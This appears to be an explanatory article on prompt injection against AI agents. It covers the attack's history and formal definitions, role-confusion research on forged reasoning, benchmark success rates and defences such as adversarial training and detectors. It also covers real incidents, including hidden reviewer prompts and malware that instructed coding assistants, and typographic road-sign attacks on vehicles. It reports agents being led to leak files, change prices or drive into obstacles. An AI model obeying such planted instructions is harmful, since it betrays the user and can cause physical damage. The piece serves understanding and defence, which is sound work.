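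sum over the developer's and user's tokens of *aⱼVhⱼ* + sum over the page's tokens of *aⱼVhⱼ*

where *hⱼ* is the vector for token *j*, *V* is a matrix learned in training, and the attention weights *aⱼ* add up to 1. The page's tokens go through the same matrix and into the same total as everyone else's.

In a toy version with one number per source, the user's request counts −2 towards calling the shopping-list tool and the sentence about basil counts +4. If the request gets 60% of the attention and the sentence 40%, the total is −1.2 + 1.6 = 0.4. A standard formula turns this total into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%, that the model calls the tool. If training teaches the model to give the sentence only 20% of the attention and the request 80%, the total falls to −0.8 and the probability to about 31%. Giving the whole page no attention would remove its influence, but then the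 model couldn't summarise it.

The role markers are tokens in the same list, and they affect the result only through this calculation. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages take precedence over the user's requests, and the user's requests take precedence over text from third parties. A well-trained model usually follows this hierarchy, but only because training has made such outputs likely. Pant and colleagues add that an attacker can type a copy of a marker into a page. Software can stop the copy from working as a marker by encoding it as ordinary characters, so forged markers are easier to deal with than the rest of the problem.

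Developers can't simply train a model to disregard every instruction on a page, because some, like the steps of a recipe, are part of the task. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a website that tells visitors to enter a code sent to their inbox.

### Naming the attack

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so even when Goodside warned in his request that the text might contain such a trick. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Later that week, a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people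 quickly got it to print nonsense and reveal its instructions.

These attackers wrote to the model themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. They hid instructions in web pages on their own computers and opened the pages in Microsoft's browser, where Bing Chat could read them. The chatbot followed the instructions, often for the rest of the conversation. In one test, it followed an instruction to summarize search results incorrectly. In a mock application built on GPT-4, planted text made the model fetch more instructions from a simulated server and then answer the user in a pirate accent.

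The planted text often only had to state a goal for Bing Chat to pursue it, without explaining how. A similar attack on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot was much less effective inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues showed that the attack could work on a real product, but they gave examples and did not measure how often it succeeded.

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, although the attacks override different people's intentions.

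| Attack | Who supplies the text | Whose intent it overrides | Who is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user | The application developer's | The developer |
| Indirect injection | Someone whose text the model reads for the user | The user's, and often the developer's | Usually the user |
| Jailbreaking | The user | The model maker's, as expressed in its safety rules | The model maker, and anyone the output harms |

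Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. Talking a plain chatbot into breaking its maker's rules is jailbreaking. One text can do both, however. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page.

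Definitions still vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* counts only attacks by a third party as prompt injection, which excludes direct injection. *Render Before Reading* (2026) calls an injection "direct" if it is in a document that the user supplies, even one written by a stranger. Under the table above, an injection in a stranger's document is indirect because the user is the victim.

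### A formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define the attack in terms of two tasks. The user's target task consists of an instruction *s* and data *x*. An application joins them, written *s* ⊕ *x*, and the model *f* returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). The attacker has an injected task with its own instruction *s*′ and data *x*′, and uses some method *A* to work it into the data:

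*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s*′, *x*′)

The attack succeeds if *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*) performs the injected task instead of the target task. In their example, a recruiter's software uses a model to answer, yes or no, whether a CV shows three years' experience with a programming tool. An applicant adds a line to the CV that instructs the model to print "yes". Here *s*′ is the instruction to print and *x*′ is the word "yes". The applicant can make the line white on a white background, so that people don't see it but the software still extracts it.

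The attacker can change *x* but not *s*, and the model itself is sound, unlike a model with a backdoor. The words "instead of" fit the CV better than the tomato page, because the agent that read the tomato page completed both tasks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) avoids this difficulty. It writes the input as a pair (*t*, *u*), where *t* holds the legitimate instructions and *u* the untrusted content, and lets the attacker insert an instruction *δ* into *u*. Content in *u* may guide the task, but it can't authorise a departure from *t*. The attack succeeds if it causes the specific violation the attacker intended, so the basil seeds count as a successful attack.

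### Role confusion

Role markers identify text that came from a tool, but a model may still act on that text as if the user had written it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who wrote a text mainly from how it sounds.

To measure which role a model assigns to text, researchers placed the same passages of ordinary web text after each of five role markers. They then trained a simple classifier, called a "role probe", to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every marker, the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations. For each token in a new text, the probe gives the probability of each role.

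Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. The average probability it assigned to this text being reasoning was 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and marked the users' messages as tool output, as if an agent had found them on a web page. Across four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of coming from the user. Changing the marker from user to tool did have some effect, lowering the probability in one model from 99.7% to 87.6%.

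The next experiments tested whether this confusion leads to successful attacks. Agents had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. Most of the models almost never complied with the plain command, though the weakest complied in 26% of attempts. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the style of the model's own, the success rate rose to 56–70%. In a related test on harmful chat requests, absurd reasons for complying worked about as often as plausible ones. But when the team kept the argument and reworded it so that it no longer sounded like the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The forged reasoning seems to have worked mainly because the models mistook it for their own.

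Ordinary injections showed a similar pattern. The team made 1,000 attempts with one fixed command placed in 212 framings, some of which stated that the user had written it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of attempts where the command scored lowest on the probe's measure of similarity to user text, and 70% in the group where it scored highest. This relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role that each framing claimed, though a framing might also work for some reason that the probe doesn't measure.

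Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks because they have memorised them, rather than because they recognise where the text came from. This fits the jump in the attacks' success rate from almost zero to more than half, though none of the experiments measures memorisation directly. The probes also covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate roles better.

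The probe recognised system text less well the further it was from the start of the context, and inserting more system markers made no difference. The decline may explain why models follow long system messages less reliably.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

SQL injection works on websites that build a database command by pasting the name a visitor types between two quotation marks. If the visitor's text contains a quotation mark, the name ends early, and the database executes the rest as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a placeholder for the name and send the name separately, so the database can only treat what the visitor types as a name.

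Willison hoped in 2022 that language models might get separate fields for instructions and data. An OpenAI model that already had separate fields was still vulnerable to prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison thought that making the separation work was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models were then designed.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. The comparison leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. A database processes instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He says that detecting injections, marking data and training models to prefer real instructions all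 try to impose this distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a **confused deputy** is a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. For example, a shared program may be allowed to overwrite any file on a computer. A user who can't edit the accounts file can destroy the accounts by asking the program to save its output under that file's name. Programmers can fix this by having the program check the user's permissions first. A language model can't reliably do the same, because it may be wrong about whose request it is handling.

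Developers should therefore limit the damage a model can do when it follows injected instructions. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an agent working with a stranger's page about tomatoes shouldn't be able to edit the user's shopping list, because the stranger can't. If a system's owner can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

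### Whether a complete fix is possible

David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), and compared it to online scams. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), says we know that prevention is impossible in the general case, although models are getting much better in specific cases. A reader commented on the post that models with a different architecture might not have the problem.

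The reader has a point, at least about the argument from architecture. Pant and colleagues offer a proof that concerns models in which trusted and untrusted text share one representation. If someone tries to tell from that representation which of two equally likely sources a text came from, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − *TV*)

where *TV* measures how far apart the two sources' distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At 0.9, even the best method is wrong 5% of the time. Single tokens certainly overlap, since developers and strangers use many of the same words. For the model's later internal states, the overlap is an assumption, which the paper supports with measurements on one small model. The proof then adds that attackers can write the same thing in endless ways, while developers can train a model on only a finite number of them.

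This shows that training alone can't guarantee safety, but not that every trained model has a working attack against it, although the proof's last step moves from the first claim to the second. In the paper's small test, two models refused all five attacks. The proof also uses an odd definition of security, which requires that a model's decisions stay the same when untrusted text changes form but keeps its meaning. An agent that obeyed an untrusted request to add basil seeds, however it was phrased, would meet that definition.

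Pant and colleagues exclude designs that keep the two kinds of text apart by construction, such as models with separate encoders or systems where outside software authorises every tool call. Ye and colleagues also suggest that better training or design might fix the confusion of roles, and list this as an open question.

Even a model that always knew where a text came from would have to decide whether to believe it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email needn't contain any instruction to the agent. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore true ones.

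Their proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker invented it. The agent must pay with the same probability *p* in both, so

chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the honest claim = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

An agent that pays 90% of the time refuses only 10% of honest claims but pays 90% of the forged ones. A human clerk with the same email would face the same choice, since the problem doesn't depend on tokens or attention. It does depend on what the agent can check. If it can look up the approval in the department's records, the honest and forged claims no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish how often two situations are indistinguishable, but they expect such checks to cover only some of the claims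 that increasingly independent agents will meet.

Some failures in their experiments can be fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly flagged an email that merely claimed to have the user's permission, but it accepted a forged message as the user's own words when the attacker put it in a quoted thread. A record of the user's real messages would expose that forgery. In another test, which had no attacker, a colleague's email combined a request the agent was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorized request in 34% of cases, but never after the user had explicitly ruled it out.

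Another approach is to accept that the model may be fooled and prevent the consequences. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an agent leaks nothing extra through injection if, before the agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. This holds even if the model obeys the attacker. In the tomato example, the agent would lose access to the shopping list on opening the page, but it doesn't need the list to write a summary.

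The proof holds only if a trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted, each injection can trigger only one tool call, and the attacker can't learn anything from the timing of messages. It also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to the basil seeds, though the same measure would keep them off the list. An agent that has to answer an email after reading it can't work without its sending tool.

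A complete fix looks least likely for tasks of that kind. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls them the deepest open problem in the field because the untrusted text has to determine what the agent does, as when an email proposes a meeting and the agent adds it to a calendar. Asking the user to approve each step helps until the user tires of reading the requests. Control over tools also doesn't protect the summary the agent writes. If text on the tomato page leads the agent to tell its user that tomatoes grow best in the dark, there is no tool call for software to block.

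## How often prompt injection succeeds and what training against it achieves

Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, followed the attacker's instructions in 0.4% of attempts in a test that used a fixed collection of attacks. It did so in 91% of attempts in another test, which used an automated attacker that had trained on the test's own scenarios. Anthropic published both results in the same document that September.

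### Results on a fixed set of attacks

The collection comes from Gray Swan, a security company that holds public contests in which people try to inject instructions into AI agents. The company worked with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to turn the contest entries into a benchmark. In each scenario, an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or paying a stranger.

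The version Anthropic used in July 2026 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, all of which had worked well across several models. By September, Gray Swan had expanded it to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | Benchmark version | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
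| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Results from the two versions aren't comparable. Opus 5 appears in both, and the rate at which attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts more than doubled. The September version has new attacks, and Gray Swan also tested the Claude models with filters that pass some requests to an older model.

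On the September version, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, which is favorable to its own products, and helped build the benchmark. However, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection detectors, while other companies' public services may have had extra safeguards. Models that served as targets in the contests tend to do worse because participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic left such models out of the September results.

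### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can often try again with different wording. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with *p* at 3.1%, this gives 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38% within 15 attempts. The measured rate was 20%, so the attempts can't have been independent. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

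If attacks work 15.5% of the time in a fifth of scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate is still 0.2 × 15.5% = 3.1%. But the chance of success within 15 attempts is only 0.2 × (1 − 0.845¹⁵), or about 18%. More attempts would hardly help, because the attacker has already succeeded in most of the scenarios where success is possible.

An older Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern over more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts, which is fairly close to the measured rate, but 99% with 100.

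An average rate can therefore mislead a company that uses an agent for one job. The company's risk is several times the published figure if that job resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios, and may be close to zero otherwise.

Attackers can also make many attempts at once. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes that agents read for their users. The attacker can expect one success if the success rate is 0.1%, and 31 if it is 3.1%. But these rates are averages over many different attacks. Agents that run on the same model are likely to react alike, so a well-designed email might work in most of the inboxes and a poor one in none.

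### Coding agents and agents that control a screen

The success rate also depends on what the agent does. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. As a coding agent in a restricted environment, the model resisted every attack, even after 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

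Those last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14. Anthropic's later screen-control tests have 14 scenarios, so if the February test did too, the safeguards protected only three more scenarios.

Neither agents that write code nor agents that use a screen are reliably safer from prompt injection, because the ranking depends on the attacker and on the safeguards around the model. On the September benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in screen tasks and 0.3% of the time in coding tasks. Anthropic also tested the model with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, and the order was reversed. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on coding tasks and in only 0.07% (two out of 2,800) on screen tasks.

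### Training a model to resist

The simplest way to teach a model the instruction hierarchy is by example. The developer shows the model a page with a planted instruction and trains it to produce an example response that ignores the instruction.

**Preference training** also shows the model the wrong response. For the tomato page, the good response is the summary alone, and the bad one is the summary plus basil seeds on the shopping list. A common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights to reduce

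loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−*βm*)))

Here *m* is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the good response over the bad one. The developer chooses *β*, which sets how quickly the loss falls as *m* grows. At the start, *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Once the odds have grown 55-fold, *m* is about 4, and with *β* at 0.5 the loss is 0.13. The two responses differ mainly in whether the assistant obeyed the page, so the model learns from that difference.

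In **reinforcement learning**, the agent attempts the user's whole task, and a program rewards it for finishing without doing what the attacker wanted. This method needs no prepared response and suits long tasks with many possible routes, but the developer still needs attacks to train on. A model can learn to recognise the attacks on a fixed list and remain vulnerable to others, so developers train a second model to invent new ones.

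Training against prompt injection works on the same idea as adversarial training for image classifiers. A developer can calculate how to change each pixel to fool a classifier, but words can't change by small amounts, so it's easier to have another language model search for text that works as an attack.

### GPT-Red

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* describes an automated attacker of this kind that OpenAI was already using in 2025 to protect its Atlas browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a much stronger one. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red with about as much computation as some of its largest runs for the later stages of model training.

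GPT-Red trained alongside a group of defending models in simulated tasks. Each task specified which text GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as success. GPT-Red sent an attack, observed the response and tried again. It earned a reward for a successful injection, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting it and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red's old attacks stopped working, so it had to find new ones.

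By the end, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to GPT-5.5. In a recreation of an earlier prompt injection contest, it found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human participants did so in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red private because it would be just as useful to criminals.

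An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, much like the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. An agent can also resist hijacking by refusing to act at all, so OpenAI checked for this and found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

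Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model failed in 3.1% of single attempts on Gray Swan's July benchmark, about 60 times as often. Gray Swan's attacks are all indirect, so the gap doesn't measure how much OpenAI's figure overstates the model's resistance. But a model trained on one attacker's output should do best against that attacker. OpenAI did run GPT-Red on tasks it had kept out of training, which shows that the resistance carries over to new tasks. That test still used the same attacker, so I would give more weight to Gray Swan's result when judging resistance to new attackers.

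### When more attacks give a weaker defence

Training on more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The last row of the table gives each copy's result against the most effective of the three.

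| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in which the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. The test was small, and the researchers had picked 40 tasks in which simple attacks worked on the untrained model. By a standard statistical test, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in 15. The result is more convincing because the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

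The researchers attribute this to attack tools reusing a trick once they find one that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but these measure only differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore use only a few tricks, and the model learns to resist only those. In earlier work, OpenAI had also found that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

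The team's own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

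The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% compared with 61.86%. That matters because agents trained by standard methods can learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

### Attackers who know the defence

Defences often look strong because their inventors tested them on attacks that already existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one, and these got past defences that had done well in their original tests. Khilar's backdoor detector failed in a similar way once an attacker trained against it.

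Anthropic cites this work as a reason to test with Shade as well as with fixed collections of attacks. Gray Swan trains Shade against older Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then runs it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In September 2026, the usual version succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. A stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Both versions attacked the same model in the same scenarios, so the low rate was due more to the usual version's weakness as an attacker than to Opus 5's defences.

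Anthropic regards this as a stress test because a real attacker doesn't usually know the exact task an agent will be doing, and 200 attempts might attract attention. These are fair points about today's typical attacker, but they don't describe the model's resistance.

In the same tests, one safeguard weakened another. Fable 5.1 has a filter that detects dangerous hacking requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding scenarios often triggered the filter, so Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger Shade. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 handled, and none worked on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the filter determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so those may have contained milder attacks.

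### Injection detectors

A detector checks the text that a tool returns before the model acts on it. Anthropic runs such detectors, which it calls probes, in many of its products. The table shows how much the probes helped against the stronger version of Shade. Each model reasoned in writing before it acted.

| Model | Successful attempts, no detector | Successful attempts, with detector | Scenarios broken, no detector | Scenarios broken, with detector |
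|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the detector stopped four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. A detector like this is valuable against a single attempt but much less so against an attacker who can try 200 times.

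Some of Anthropic's products add a second classifier, which blocks dangerous actions instead of suspicious text. In a test with 110 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with both classifiers on. Even if the 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the safeguards. Given the Shade results, I wouldn't assume that adapted attacks would also fail every time.

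Detectors can also interfere with the user's task. Zorz mentions PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards what it flags. If an attacker adds an instruction to an email the user needs, discarding the email stops the attack but may also leave the agent unable to do its job.

### Attacks on products in use

OpenAI's test on a vending machine shows how an attacker might succeed without making hundreds of attempts on the real target. An AI agent ran the machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red first tested attacks on a simulation of the agent, then used the best one on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

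GPT-Red had a description of the system, which an outsider might not have. But many agents run on models that anyone can pay to use, so an attacker can build a rough copy of the agent and practise attacks on it unnoticed.

Some researchers have already used indirect prompt injection to seek good reviews of their papers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research preprints with hidden text that told AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. Some authors had made the text white or too small for a person to read. Nikkei did not count how many reviews the instructions changed.

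Thieves used an AI assistant more directly in August 2025, when they published altered versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. According to the Nx maintainers, the altered versions checked the victim's computer for an AI coding assistant and instructed it to search for files that might contain cryptocurrency wallets or other secrets. The thieves could already run code on these computers, so the assistant only saved them from writing their own search program. A detector that checks web pages and emails would not have caught the instruction, because the assistant received it as if the user had typed it.

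## Road signs that carry written commands

A prompt injection can also reach a model through a camera. Vision-language models accept both images and text, so they can read an instruction on a poster as well as one on a web page. Engineers have started using these models to plan what robots, drones and cars do.

### From labels to commands

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches each of several written descriptions, then classified the apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a **typographic attack**.

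CLIP could only match pictures with descriptions, so the label could only change how it classified the apple. Newer models answer questions and write plans, so words in a picture can also act as instructions. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) calls this typographic prompt injection and notes that models differ widely in how vulnerable they are.

### How CHAI designs a sign

In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used typographic attacks against machines that move. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine. They presented the work in 2026 at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security.

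Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can put a sign or a screen in the camera's view but can't touch the vehicle or its software. In this black-box attack, the attacker can send the model pictures and see its answers, and also knows its task and system prompt. The researchers argue that product documents often disclose such prompts, or that the prompts leak, but a commercial car's prompt may be harder to get.

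Simply holding up a sign often fails. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, the model correctly kept the car stopped despite a one-word sign telling it to go. When the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word, the model drove on. They therefore treat the wording and the appearance as one optimisation problem:

choose *π* to maximise the number of pictures *Iᵢ* for which *f*(*p*, *g*(*Iᵢ*; *π*)) = *yᵢ*

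Here *π* describes the sign, *g* pastes it into the picture, *p* is the model's prompt, and *yᵢ* is the answer the attacker wants. One sign has to work on many pictures, as Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had to. Eykholt and colleagues could use the gradient, but CHAI can use only the model's answers, so it searches in two stages.

The first stage finds promising words. A second language model generates short phrases, and software pastes each one into the pictures in high-contrast colours and queries the target. The second model then generates more phrases based on which ones worked. In the experiments, the list had ten phrases.

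The second stage tries random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps those that fool the target in the most pictures, and draws the next combinations mostly from similar ones. The method can also vary the sign's font, size and position, but Burbano and colleagues left these out of the search to use fewer queries.

### Success rates in four settings

In the landing test, a drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts the sign on the crowded one. The driving test uses DriveLM, an agent that sends a vision-language model a series of questions about pictures from six car cameras and then picks an action. In the tracking test, a drone searches for a particular police car, and the attacker puts lettering on an ordinary car. The fourth test uses a small real vehicle.

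The researchers compared CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier typographic attack, on two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The last column is for pictures that CHAI had not used to design the sign.

| Test | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new pictures |
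|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

CHAI worked almost as well against GPT-4o on new pictures as on the old ones. It had less effect on InternVL than its success rate suggests, because that model often made the dangerous choice even when no sign was present. On the new driving pictures, it did so 33.1% of the time, so CHAI added only about 18 percentage points.

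SceneTAP writes a sign for one picture at a time and gets no feedback on whether the sign worked, so part of CHAI's lead probably comes from trying many signs on the target. When Burbano and colleagues used CHAI to design a separate sign for each landing picture, its success rate on GPT-4o rose to 84.4%, but those signs worked only 48.4% of the time on new pictures.

The words matter more than the colours. In the landing test on GPT-4o, a poor phrase in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time, while phrases from CHAI's list worked 25.5% in plain black and white. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%, but the black-and-white test used every phrase on the list, so some of the rise from 25.5% may come from picking the best phrase. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the research, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* that the team doesn't yet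 know why appearance makes such a difference.

To test the real vehicle, the researchers printed the signs and parked a second robot in its way. With no sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4.3% of cases. With a sign on the parked robot, it did so in 87.8% of cases, and with a sign off to the side, in 92.5%. The rates for InternVL, in the same order, were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then concluded from the sign that it was safe to go ahead.

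Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also got DriveLM to turn left while pedestrians were crossing. An attacker could choose a language that bystanders don't understand. Burbano and colleagues show an example for each language but don't report how often the signs work in each.

### Written commands compared with sticker patterns

| | Sticker pattern | Written command |
|---|---|---|
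| Can a person read it? | No, it looks like graffiti or meaningless shapes | Yes, if they know the language |
| Does the attacker need a model's internals? | Usually those of the target or a similar model | No |
| Does it carry over to other models? | Often poorly | Sometimes, depending on the words and the model |
| What does it change? | Usually what the model perceives | Usually what the model decides |
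| Which defence applies? | Adversarial training, certified patch defences | Judging whether the sign has authority and the action is safe |

An attacker may not need to query the target model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes signs designed without access to the target or knowledge of what its user had asked. The researchers chose phrases that another model could read easily and addressed the target by name. In tests on a real ground vehicle with a camera, the signs worked in 80–98% of attempts across six models, all now outdated. But the researchers had given every model the same name, and they counted an attack as successful if the target's answer contained a certain word.

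The evidence is mixed on whether a sign that works on one model also works on others. CHAI's signs were optimised separately for each model, so its results on new pictures don't answer this question. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested the same 20 printed notes on three models that planned a robot arm's movements as it sorted fruit and vegetables into baskets. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note written as an order from the operator worked 80% of the time on average across the three models. Another, styled as a system update, worked 86% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Qwen. Notes that only looked like labels never worked.

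In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) computed faint noise that made an open model follow the attacker's instruction 94% of the time. The same kind of noise worked at most 14% of the time on a second model and about 1% of the time on GPT-4o.

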